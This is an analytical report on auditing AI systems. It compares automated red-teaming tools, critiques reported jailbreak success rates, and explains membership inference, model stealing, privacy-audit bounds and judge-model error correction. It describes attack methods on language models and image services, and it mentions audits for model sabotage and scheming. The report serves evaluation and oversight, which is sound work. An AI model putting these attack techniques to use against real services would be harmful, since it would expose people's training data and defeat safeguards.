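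Yang and colleagues' code scanner treats everything it reads as possibly hostile, in case a provider has hidden instructions there to mislead it.

### Three tools compared

Petri runs on Inspect, a free testing framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Inspect handles the connections to the models, the logs and the isolated machines for running untrusted code. According to Anthropic, the institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. At least one public body can therefore use such a tool, though it employs specialists.

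PyRIT comes from Microsoft's red team. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page describes parts that the user combines: goals, attack strategies, connections to targets, and scorers that judge the replies. The third tool is an agent from the security company Dreadnode. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents it as a replacement for having users assemble such parts themselves. The user types what they want to test, and the agent picks the attacks, writes the program that runs them and summarises the results.

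| | Petri 3.0 | PyRIT | Dreadnode's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A goal in plain English, three models and their access keys | A target, goals, an attack strategy and a scorer, or a ready-made scenario | A goal in plain English, a target and access to Dreadnode's platform |
| How the user works | Typed commands or Python | Typed commands, Python or a graphical interface | Conversation in a terminal window |
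| What chooses the next step | The attacker model | The strategy that the user selected | A strategy that the agent selected from more than 45 |
| What comes out | Transcripts, scores and reasons that cite messages | A database of conversations and scores | Findings graded by severity, dashboards and a PDF report |

Petri's more than 170 built-in goals would save the official some work. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* says that running them all typically takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount. But Petri normally writes the system prompt itself, so the official would be testing the model underneath the bank's chatbot without the bank's instructions. To test the chatbot as customers use it, a programmer would have to write a connection to it. PyRIT has an advantage here because it can send messages to any web address or operate a website through an automated browser.

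PyRIT requires more work from its user, however. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), an outside evaluation by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, relied on Python scripts and found no official library of attacks. PyRIT kept detailed logs but didn't produce a formal report. It also didn't test an agent's real tools or permissions, so a test in which the chatbot "gains" administrator rights only shows how the model describes having them. The evaluation came out in June 2026, and version 1.0 followed in July, according to the *PyRIT* page of Rubinlake, a consultancy, so some of these gaps may have closed.

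Dreadnode's agent is the only one of the three that produces something that looks like a finished audit report, so it is the best test of whether a non-specialist could rely on such a report.

### The Llama Scout case study

Dheekonda and colleagues say that their agent cuts red teaming from weeks to hours. All three work for Dreadnode and have a commercial interest in the claim. Their evidence is a test of Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025. They gave the agent 68 goals, some asking for harmful content and others for biased content. The agent used three attack strategies and four ways of rewording or disguising a request. It made 674 attacks with 7,727 individual attempts in about three hours, without anyone writing code.

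The headline attack success rate of 85% doesn't match the table of outcomes, which lists 401 full successes, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Those counts give a rate of 62.5%, even with the partial successes included. The 85% seems to come from dividing 573 "findings" by 674 attacks. Those findings include 152 of low severity, and the totals only add up if the same 152 attacks were also counted as refusals. The success rates for the three strategies are 96%, 100% and 100%, which can't average to 85% either, so they must measure something else. An official who used the 85% figure in a decision would have overstated the success rate by more than a third.

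The severity grades also need careful reading. Each grade depends on the category of the attacker's goal and on a score for how completely the target did what the attacker asked. Instructions for self-harm and a job advertisement with gendered language both scored 1.0, but the first was graded "critical" and the second "high" because their goals fell into different categories. The agent also tags each finding with entries from security and risk frameworks, such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. These tags are based on the type of goal and attack, but an official could easily mistake them for evidence that the service broke a rule.

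Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged them. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that judge models make mistakes. Their platform lets a person reclassify any finding, then recalculates the totals, but they don't report reclassifying any findings for Llama Scout.

The "weeks" in the claim is their estimate of how long the work takes with other tools, since they didn't time anyone doing it. They say a full assessment with their agent would take days. They also didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, which they note would need a controlled experiment.

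### Automated against manual attacks

Dheekonda and colleagues cite an earlier Dreadnode study as evidence that automation beats manual work. Pearce and Landers also worked on that study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 13 months of records from Crucible, a free Dreadnode site where people practise attacking language models. In a typical challenge, the user tries to make a model reveal a secret string. The site can check the string, so it doesn't need a judge model to decide whether the attack succeeded.

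The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Mulla and colleagues treated each user's work on each challenge as one case and counted it as a success if the user eventually solved the challenge. Users who automated at least part of their work succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Only 347 cases, about one in twenty, involved any automation. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 cases where they relied on automation entirely, and in 63.1% of the 187 where they combined automation with manual work.

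A gap of 22 percentage points is large, but automation may not have caused it. Users chose their own methods, and Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the records who had automated. They began with simple rules, such as counting a session of more than 1,000 messages as automated and one of ten or fewer as manual. Someone who sent five messages and lost interest would count as a manual failure. Language models later classified the doubtful sessions. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the comparison is partly between persistent people and casual ones. People who can write an attack script are probably also better at the task without one.

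Another bias may instead hide some of automation's advantage. Mulla and colleagues point out that users had little reason to automate a challenge they could solve by hand in minutes, so they used automation disproportionately on the hard ones. That would lower automation's overall success rate. It also helps explain why successful manual users were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for those who used automation.

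Individual challenges provide too little data to settle the matter. On one, 75% of the people who automated their attacks succeeded, compared with 8% of those who worked manually, but only about four people used automation.

The study also provides little evidence about attack agents, because "automated" here mostly means that a person supplied the ideas and wrote a script. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a more relevant Dreadnode benchmark from 2025, AIRTBench, in which leading models working on their own solved up to 61% of 70 challenges. Models have improved a great deal since then. But solving a puzzle by finding a secret string is easier to define, and probably easier to automate, than finding out whether a bank's chatbot mistreats people in a crisis.

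### What automation finds and what it misses

Automation is good at trying many variations of a known idea. In one Crucible challenge, a script extracted a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Automation also makes it easy to repeat a set of attacks whenever the provider updates the model, or to run them in a dozen languages. Srivastava and colleagues note that developers train safeguards mainly on English and that these safeguards often work less well in other languages.

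Mulla and colleagues conclude that people should supply the creative ideas and leave the systematic searching to machines. In one example that supports this, a user got the secret in 12 attempts by disguising a request as a guessing game. Their figures give the conclusion less support. On one challenge that they class as systematic search, the successful manual users were 6.7 times faster than the automated ones. Techniques that they associate with human creativity succeeded 37.1 percentage points more often when automated. It seems hard to predict from the type of task which method will do better.

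An agent tests only the goals it receives. Dheekonda and colleagues' goals for Llama Scout didn't include leaking customers' data, so their results don't measure that risk, however many attacks the agent ran. Similarly, a bank worried about unlawful debt advice needs someone who knows the law to write a goal for it. Tools that choose from a catalogue can also miss attacks that aren't in it yet.

A fixed list of attacks is the easiest test to run and to pass. Srivastava and colleagues cite research on a range of defences with reported attack success rates near zero on fixed tests. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Agents that revise their inputs reduce this problem, but they don't remove the language problem, because the attacker and judge models also learned mostly from English. A test that ends after 30 turns also can't detect harm that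 builds up over weeks, for example through a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

### What audit-ready results would require

Srivastava and colleagues argue that automated red teaming will have to produce "audit-ready artifacts" as regulation takes hold. For each attempt, a tester should keep the input, the output, the judge model's verdict and the rule the output violated. The file on the whole system should explain the system's risk level and the threats the tester considered. It should also link each finding to its fix and include a repeat test showing that the fix still works in later versions.

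They also want more than one judge model, a sample checked by people, and disclosure of the judge models' instructions. Because the success rate can vary between sessions, they recommend reporting a figure based on repeated runs. Attacks on a bank's chatbot should concern banking, since a success rate based on unrelated requests could mislead.

Three people at Infosys, an IT services company, made these recommendations, and the review supports them only loosely. Its search terms included words as general as "automated" and "algorithmic", which brought in a lot of work on image recognition. The search left out the preprint server arXiv, although many of the red-teaming papers the review discusses are preprints. The review also doesn't combine the papers' results into an overall estimate. The list is still a sensible standard for assessing the tools.

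All three tools keep the conversations and verdicts. Petri can rescore an old transcript with a different judge model, which makes it easy to see how much the verdict depends on the judge. Repeating the test itself is harder because, as *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out, Petri's attacker model invents the surroundings afresh each time, so two runs of the "same" scenario may differ in ways that affect the result. Meridian Labs advises users to compare scores between runs and not to read much into a single number. An official could then say that one bank's chatbot did worse than another's, or worse than it did in March, but would struggle to interpret a score of 6 on its own.

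Outside testers have to rely on the provider to explain how it fixed a problem they found. A tester can show that a bank's chatbot helped a customer in crisis empty their savings, and can rerun the scenario after the bank reports a repair. But only the bank knows what it changed, and whether it fixed the general fault or just blocked the messages in the tester's report.

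## The access an attack test needs

The official testing the age service can send it photographs and receive answers. That is enough to run some attacks, but rarely enough to find out how well they worked. Deeper access to the model doesn't help measure their success, because the missing information is about the training data.

### What each level of access allows

The table lists the main levels of access, roughly from the least a provider might offer to the most. Providers don't have to follow that order. For example, a provider could hand over training records but keep the weights secret.

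| What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Labels or plain text only | Membership inference from repeated queries, model stealing, most red teaming |
| Probabilities | Membership inference from confidence, closer copies of the model, reconstruction of inputs |
| Embeddings or other internal values | Attribute inference |
| Weights | Attacks that calculate the most effective change to an input, retraining, inspection of the model's workings |
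| Training records | Scores for membership inference and data reconstruction, direct inspection of the data |
| Shadow models from the provider | Membership inference tuned on models built like the target |

Wu and colleagues measured what an attacker loses when a service stops returning probabilities. They gave the agent InferPilot a script for an attack that needs only labels, and it chose that attack when the service returned nothing else. Such attacks send several altered copies of a record, such as a photograph shifted by a few pixels, and check how often the label stays correct. A model tends to label the altered copies correctly more often when the original photograph was in its training data.

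The next table gives the accuracy of membership inference against one service from each image collection. The last column comes from the main experiment and gives the higher accuracy of two attacks that use probabilities.

| Service | Labels only | Threshold on probabilities | Better of two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.745 | 0.841 | 0.855 |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.778 | 0.866 | 0.888 |
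| AFAD (age bands) | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.918 |
| CelebA (facial classes) | 0.749 | 0.816 | 0.815 |
| UTKFace (race) | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.746 |

On UTKFace, the label attack did slightly better than the threshold attack, even though it had less information. The threshold attack therefore made poor use of the probabilities. Having only labels is no advantage, because anyone with the probabilities can take the most probable class as the label and run the label attack too.

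Without the probabilities, the attack on the age service is either almost as accurate or about eight percentage points less accurate, depending on the comparison. Even after the larger drop, the attack is still accurate. Hiding the probabilities therefore does little to protect a provider's training data, at least if its model has memorised as heavily as these did. The official should still run the test when a provider hides the probabilities.

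The label attack needs more queries, and providers often limit them. Wu and colleagues tested model stealing with a limit of 3,000 queries. They gave the agent an extra action that estimates how useful each image would be for training the copy, so that it could query the most useful ones. On CelebA, the copy's accuracy rose from 0.348 with randomly chosen images to 0.420. Copies of the CelebA services had scored between 0.518 and 0.559 without a limit, so selecting images recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the limit. The gains on the other four collections were much smaller, between 0.010 and 0.023.

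If the official sends 20 altered copies of each photograph, 3,000 queries cover only 150 photographs. Lifting the query limit for an audit is probably the easiest concession for a provider to make, since it reveals no secrets and takes only some computing time.

The next levels generally need the provider's help, because few services have a reason to return embeddings to their customers. On its form for organisations that want to try PANAME, CNIL asks which values they can supply. The options include the model's raw scores, its loss and the gradients of its last layer (a gradient shows how a small change in a value would affect the loss). The organisation can load the model directly, connect through an internal address, or supply predictions computed in advance. With the last option, the tester gets only a file of predictions, which is enough for a simple membership test provided they came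 from the deployed model.

Access to a model's weights probably improves membership inference less than one might expect given their secrecy. The simplest attack uses only the loss, which the tester can calculate from the model's output probabilities. Gradients may make the attack more accurate, but the tester can't use them to determine which photographs it classified correctly.

### Known members and non-members

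Suppose the official submits a woman's photograph and the attack classifies it as a member. To judge how far to trust that answer, the official needs to know how often the attack is right about this service. Measuring that requires some photographs the official already knows are members and some the official knows are not.

InferPilot could run the attack with only black-box access, but its accuracy figures also depended on Wu and colleagues' knowledge of the training data. They had this knowledge because they trained the target models themselves.

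Data reconstruction has the same problem, because Wu and colleagues scored it by comparing the reconstructed images with the real training images. Model stealing is easier to score because it requires only faces with known ages. Attribute inference requires faces with a known value for the sensitive trait, and public collections include both kinds of data. An outsider can therefore score these two attacks without help, but of the four attacks, they reveal the least about the people in the training photographs.

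An agent with no records known to be in the service's training data could still report a membership score by testing the attack on its own shadow model, whose training records are known. But that score measures leakage from the shadow model, and a non-specialist could easily mistake it for a result about the service.

The provider is the obvious source of known members. Developers normally hold back some of their data to test the finished model. If they choose the held-back photographs at random, these make ideal non-members, because they differ from the training photographs only by chance. The official would also need enough photographs of both kinds. Suppose the attack sorts 60% of them correctly. With 50 members and 50 non-members, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the result could still be due to chance. With 500 of each, the margin is about three points.

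The official, not the provider, should pick the sample. A provider could otherwise offer only photographs that its model has largely forgotten. It could also mislabel some training photographs as "held back", which would make the attack look less accurate. Even an honest provider may be reluctant to send police mugshots to another organisation, perhaps for good data protection reasons.

Another way is to plant marked records before training. The official could prepare 1,000 artificial faces and toss a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the vendor's training data. The two groups would differ only by chance, so if the attack can tell them apart reliably, the model must have retained something about the planted faces.

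For a language model trained on web pages, a tester can check without the developer's cooperation whether a string published online was in the training data. The tester writes 1,000 random strings in the same format, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the rest private. After training, the tester measures the model's loss on all of them. If the published string was not in the training data, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. To measure the loss, the tester needs a service that returns probabilities.

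Planting records can't help test a model already in use. The developer might also filter out the planted records, or the model might memorise them more or less easily than ordinary ones. If a planted string ranks first, that is strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but a string that ranks 400th may never have reached the training data.

The official might also find people who remember uploading their photographs to the vendor. Each could supply a second photograph, taken the same day but never uploaded, to serve as a non-member. The members and non-members would be fairly well matched, but the vendor may not have trained on every upload, so some photographs could be wrongly labelled as members. Reaching 500 would also take many volunteers.

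### Why newer records make bad non-members

If the vendor finished training its model in January, a photograph taken in June can't be in the training data. The official could collect any number of photographs known to be non-members this way, at no cost and without asking anyone.

But the two groups then differ in age as well as membership. Suppose a tester compares web pages written before a language model's training with pages written afterwards, and half of the newer pages mention the current year. A rule that labels pages that mention that year as non-members and all others as members would correctly classify all the members and half the non-members, for an accuracy of 75% without querying the model.

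Face photographs can differ in similar ways. If the known members are mugshots and the non-members are recent selfies, the lighting and background will separate the two groups. The difference can also hide a leak. Recent selfies may be so clear that the model is more confident about them than about the blurred mugshots it trained on, so a threshold attack would misclassify many images in both groups.

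Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed how common this problem was in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). They took eight published collections of members and non-members that researchers had used to test attacks on large models, and tested whether they could separate the two groups without looking at any model, using clues such as dates and characteristic words. These "blind" methods beat the best published attacks on all eight. The earlier high scores were therefore not evidence that the models leaked their training data.

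The same problem persists two years later in the Flickr benchmark, which both AutoMIA teams used to test their agents. Tran and colleagues found the flaw with a classifier given only the photographs.

An official can run the same check by training a classifier to separate the two groups before sending anything to the service. If the classifier can tell them apart, the official needs better-matched records. If it can't, that is reassuring, but another classifier might have found a difference. If the attack outperforms the blind classifier, that doesn't prove a leak, because the attack may be making better use of the same differences between the groups.

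A provider willing to train extra models can avoid the comparison between groups. It could take 1,000 training photographs and train ten shadow models, each on a random half. About five of the models would then have trained on any given photograph. The tester could compare their confidence on that photograph with the confidence of the models that hadn't trained on it, and lighting or background couldn't explain a consistent difference. These results would also give the tester a reference for judging the real service's answer about the same photograph.

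This mainly tests the provider's training method, so the tester still has to check that the deployed model was trained the same way. It also requires ten training runs, which is manageable for a small image model but prohibitive for a large language model. In its form, CNIL asks organisations whether they could supply shadow models alongside the target and, if not, whether the main obstacle is computing power, code or the software framework.

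### The case for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors should often get much more than black-box access, mainly because a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but generally can't establish that there are none. Someone who has sent 10,000 messages to the bank's chatbot doesn't know how it would respond to the next one.

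An auditor who has the model's weights can search for attacks more efficiently. Gradients show which changes to an input will do most to make the model fail, while a black-box attacker has to find those changes by trial and error. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models and then also worked on the closed ones. An auditor who can retrain the model slightly can also find harmful abilities that the developer's safety training has hidden but not removed.

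Casper and colleagues also think a model's internal values can support conclusions that its answers can't. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservatives or liberals. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples. If a classifier can't tell from the chatbot's internal values which kind of user it's talking to, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt to the user's politics. They admit such methods are imperfect, and a better classifier might still find the information.

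A black-box tester sees only the output of the whole service, not of its separate parts. If a bank's chatbot refuses a harmful request, the tester can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter caught its answer, and so can't predict what would happen if the bank changed the filter. A developer that knows the test questions could also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault.

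*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works with any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage matters for the bank's chatbot because the charity's complaint is about what customers experience, and customers talk to the model and its filter together. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough, but they suggest different priorities for a regulator with limited bargaining power.

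Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence concerns inputs designed to make models fail. Black-box attackers have improved since early 2024, partly because of agents like those that now red-team chatbots, so the practical advantage of having the weights may have shrunk. This improvement doesn't change the argument about proving that there are no failures.

For the age service, the more useful proposal is "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor needs the training records to score a membership test, but doesn't need the weights, because the test can be run through the ordinary public address. An auditor with the records could also search them directly for mugshots, but would still need the attack to find out whether someone else could discover that a particular person's mugshot was there.

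### Secrecy and supervised access

Providers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets, and people could also misuse a leaked model. Outside evaluations take up staff time and can delay a release. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

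They describe several ways to give auditors deep access while keeping the model on the provider's servers. One is an interface that runs the auditor's code on the model but doesn't let the auditor copy the weights. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits the finished code to run on the real ones. This would suit the age service well because the official's scripts could compare members with non-members and return only the scores, without releasing any mugshots.

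Such interfaces are hard to design because a small portion of the weights may be harmless to share, while some other values could let an auditor reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a provider objects to a request.

Auditors can also work in a secure room at the provider's offices, which gives them more freedom but costs more. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear sites, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, can add protection. Casper and colleagues point out that competitors regularly try to hire a developer's employees, who may therefore be a greater risk than auditors.

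The leading AI companies began to accept arrangements of this kind in early 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the pilot's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

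Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It shares this sensitive information with evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

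Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic report show how much the terms can differ. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of their review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions.

For the second review, METR also received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but under the approach to transparency that METR published in October, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. Unlike Anthropic, METR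 finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A right to disclose redactions would be valuable in any audit, because without it a reader can't tell whether the assessor found no problems or the provider removed them from the report.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this kind of access because testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses the model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion.

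OpenAI's arrangements are narrower so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which the outside research group will review OpenAI's own alignment tests at OpenAI's offices. This is one of four such agreements. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. When access is voluntary, a provider can give less than it promised, and whether a regulator can require more depends on the law.

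These assessments concern dangerous behaviour by powerful models, not leaks of training records, so they don't show how to run a membership test. But they weaken the claim that secrecy rules out deeper access, since these companies have more valuable secrets than an age-check vendor. The official would also need much less access. They could run a membership test of the age service at the vendor's offices in a day or two, without access to the weights, if the vendor let them draw a few hundred photographs from its training set and a few hundred from those it had held back from training.

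## What a successful or failed attack proves

Suppose the vendor agrees, and the official runs the membership test on the age service. If the attack identifies training photographs far more often than chance, the model leaks information about its training data. If it doesn't, the official knows only that this attack, with these settings and this much effort, found no leak. An attack with a better shadow model might still find one.

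A single transcript in which a bank's chatbot helps a customer in crisis to empty their savings proves that this can happen. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". Finding only harmless transcripts, even a thousand of them, doesn't prove that it can't happen.

With statistics, a successful attack can show the minimum size of a leak, and a long run of failures can show how rare the bad behaviour probably is. Each calculation holds only under certain conditions, which attack agents easily violate.

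### Accuracy and error rates

The official tests the attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attack flags 60 of the members and 10 of the non-members as training photographs. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of members it flags, is 6%. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it flags, is 1%.

The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the attack's accuracy on members and on non-members. The attack correctly classified 6% of the members and 99% of the non-members, so its balanced accuracy was 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, 60 of the 70 photographs it flagged were members, so a flagged photograph was six times as likely to be a member as a non-member.

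The table compares this attack with two others.

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Balanced accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 52.5% | 6.0 |
| Indiscriminate | 525 | 475 | 52.5% | 1.1 |
| Accurate on average | 822 | 178 | 82.2% | 4.6 |

The first two attacks have the same accuracy, but a flag from the second is almost no evidence. The third has InferPilot's average accuracy, assuming its errors fell equally on both groups. A flag from the first, cautious attack is stronger evidence than a flag from the third, although the cautious attack would look like a failure if judged by accuracy. Wu and colleagues score membership inference by accuracy alone, so an official using the same measure could clear a service that badly exposes a few people.

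Privacy researchers prefer to fix the false positive rate at a low value, such as 1% or 0.1%, and report the true positive rate there, because an attacker may need only a few reliable results. A blackmailer looking for people with police records, for example, doesn't need to classify every photograph correctly. The measure needs plenty of data, however, since with 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% is one misclassified photograph.

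The chance that a particular flagged photograph was in the training data depends on the share of members among the photographs tested, as well as on the ratio of six. Half of the photographs in this test were members, a much higher share than normal. If someone ran the same attack on 10,000 photographs of which 100 were members, it would flag about 6 members and 99 non-members, so only about 6% of its flags would be right. The test proves that the service leaks, but it would be weak evidence that the vendor had used one particular woman's mugshot.

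### A lower bound on the leak

Differential privacy turns these error rates into a measure of leakage. It is a mathematical guarantee about a training process, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. A process satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if adding or removing one record never changes the probability of any outcome by more than this:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

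A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ = 0, the record makes no difference at ε = 0, can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most about 55 times as likely at ε = 4.

"The attack flags this record" is one such outcome. Its probability is the TPR if the record was in the training data and the FPR if it wasn't, so TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging this gives

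ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

With δ = 0, the official's figures give a lower bound on ε of ln(0.06 / 0.01) = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. But those rates are estimated from a sample, and their 95% confidence intervals allow a TPR as low as 4.6% and an FPR as high as 1.8%. With those values, the bound falls to about 0.9.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) explains that a proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on ε, while an attack gives a lower one. A valid lower bound of 0.9 would show that a vendor's promise of 0.5 was false. The same bound would be consistent with a promise of 4 but would not confirm it. An attack that flags included and excluded training records equally often gives a lower bound of ln 1 = 0, which holds for every training process, however leaky.

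The gap between the two limits can be wide. Steinke and colleagues used white-box access to audit an image classifier with a proven upper limit of 4 on ε, and showed that ε was at least 1.8. The true value could be anywhere in between. A stronger attack might have raised the lower limit, or a better proof might have reduced the upper one.

A vendor with a proof that its training algorithm is differentially private still needs an audit, because the software may not implement the algorithm correctly. The standard method limits how far each record can influence a training step and then adds random noise. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, list ways the software can depart from this method, including adding the wrong amount of noise and sampling records incorrectly.

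An auditor looking for such faults can plant records that are unusually easy to recognise. Differential privacy guarantees protection for every possible record, so a leak of even a very unusual one disproves the guarantee. But that leak may reveal little about ordinary photographs, so it may not answer the official's question about ordinary people.

### When the bound holds

The calculation requires that members and non-members differ only by chance, as they would if a coin toss decided each record's membership or the vendor held back photographs at random.

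It also treats the 2,000 photographs as independent trials, even though they all went through the same model and an accident of training could affect many of the answers at once. The traditional solution is to train hundreds or thousands of models, some with a particular record and some without it, which a vendor is unlikely to do for an audit.

Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit a differential privacy claim with one training run. The tester tosses a coin for each of many records, trains the model on the ones that come up heads, and has the attack guess the toss for the records it is most confident about. If ε-differential privacy holds with δ = 0, the attack is no more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), even though all the guesses concern the same model. If the attack guesses right more often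 than that probability could plausibly produce, that value of ε is too small.

Suppose the coin tosses had put 1,000 of the official's photographs into the training data and left 1,000 out, and the official had decided in advance that the attack would pick the 70 photographs it rated most likely to be members. It gets 60 right. If ε were 1.2, the attack would get at least 60 right only about 5% of the time, so the official can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.2. This bound is higher than 0.9 because the method tests all the guesses together, without worst-case assumptions about two separate rates.

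Later work has concentrated on how close such a bound comes to the true value. Training many models can eventually reach that value, but *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out that Steinke and colleagues had left open whether a single run can. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports reaching it in several settings. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) obtains higher bounds by using the attack's scores without first turning them into yes-or-no guesses. However, Dorseuil and colleagues say that one-run audits still fall short of the true value when the tester has only black-box access.

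None of this helps with a service whose vendor never tossed coins to decide which records to train on. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and Even, 2026) starts from fixed sets of known members and non-members and corrects for the differences between them. One correction lowers the overall bound, and the other adjusts the guess about each record. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) uses the available non-members to estimate how the attack would have scored non-members that resembled the training data. These methods suit the official best, since the age service is already in use. But instead of coin tosses, they rely on a statistical model of how the member and non-member photographs differ, and the official would need a specialist to judge that model.

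### Picking the best result

The attack flags a record when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Many researchers try several thresholds on their test records and report the one that gives the highest bound. Dorseuil and colleagues show that the stated confidence level is then wrong, because a threshold can give the highest bound partly by luck.

One simulation study ran 10,000 audits in each setting on a process whose true leakage was known. A 95% lower bound on leakage should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. When the best threshold was chosen after seeing the results, the bound exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits, and larger samples made the problem worse. A regulator using this method could wrongly accuse nearly one in five compliant vendors.

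The remedy is to fix the threshold in advance, or to choose it on some of the records and calculate the bound on the rest. Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed published audits with valid methods, and the bounds fell by 5% to 93%, including 13% to 34% for Steinke and colleagues' one-run audit. Part of each drop occurs because the corrections are overcautious, so the original figures remain reasonable estimates, though they can't support an accusation.

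Attack agents can try many attacks with little effort, which makes it easy to mistake a lucky score for a successful attack. Running InferPilot five times protects the official against one bad run, but the highest of the five scores is biased upward. Suppose the attack is useless and the official tests it on 50 members and 50 non-members. A single run will score 50% on average, but the best of five will average about 56% if the runs err independently. The official should use one set of known records to choose the best run and a fresh set to score it.

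### No failures in 300 conversations

The official now holds 300 test conversations with the bank's chatbot, choosing each one independently and at random from the kind that the charity complained about. The chatbot behaves well in all of them. If it misbehaved in a share p of such conversations, the chance of no failures in 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 1%. The official can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%.

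Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get the same answer. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Even a low rate can matter, because if the bank has 100,000 such conversations a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 failures.

A red-teaming agent doesn't choose its conversations at random, because it builds each attempt on the results of earlier ones. Three hundred failed attempts might be 300 versions of one bad idea, in which case they provide little more evidence than one trial. Or the agent might have searched cleverly for the chatbot's weakest point, in which case its failure would be more reassuring than 300 random conversations. The formula gives 1% in both cases, but that figure doesn't apply to either.

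The official can make the calculation valid by counting whole searches. If the agent starts afresh 300 times, with a new randomly chosen goal and the same limit on attempts each time, and never succeeds, then a search of this kind probably succeeds less than 1% of the time. This result applies only to this agent and this limit, and a better agent could still succeed often.

### When the judge model is wrong

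The examples so far assume that someone can recognise a failure. In automated red teaming, a judge model does this, and its mistakes can greatly change the result.

Two numbers describe a judge model's reliability. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of failed attempts that it correctly rejects. Suppose a judge model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reports that 10% of attacks on the chatbot succeeded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

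true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimated true success rate is therefore (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. In 1,000 attempts, about 59 would succeed, and the judge model would correctly count 53 of them. It would also wrongly count 47 of the 941 failures as successes, so nearly half of the reported successes would be false.

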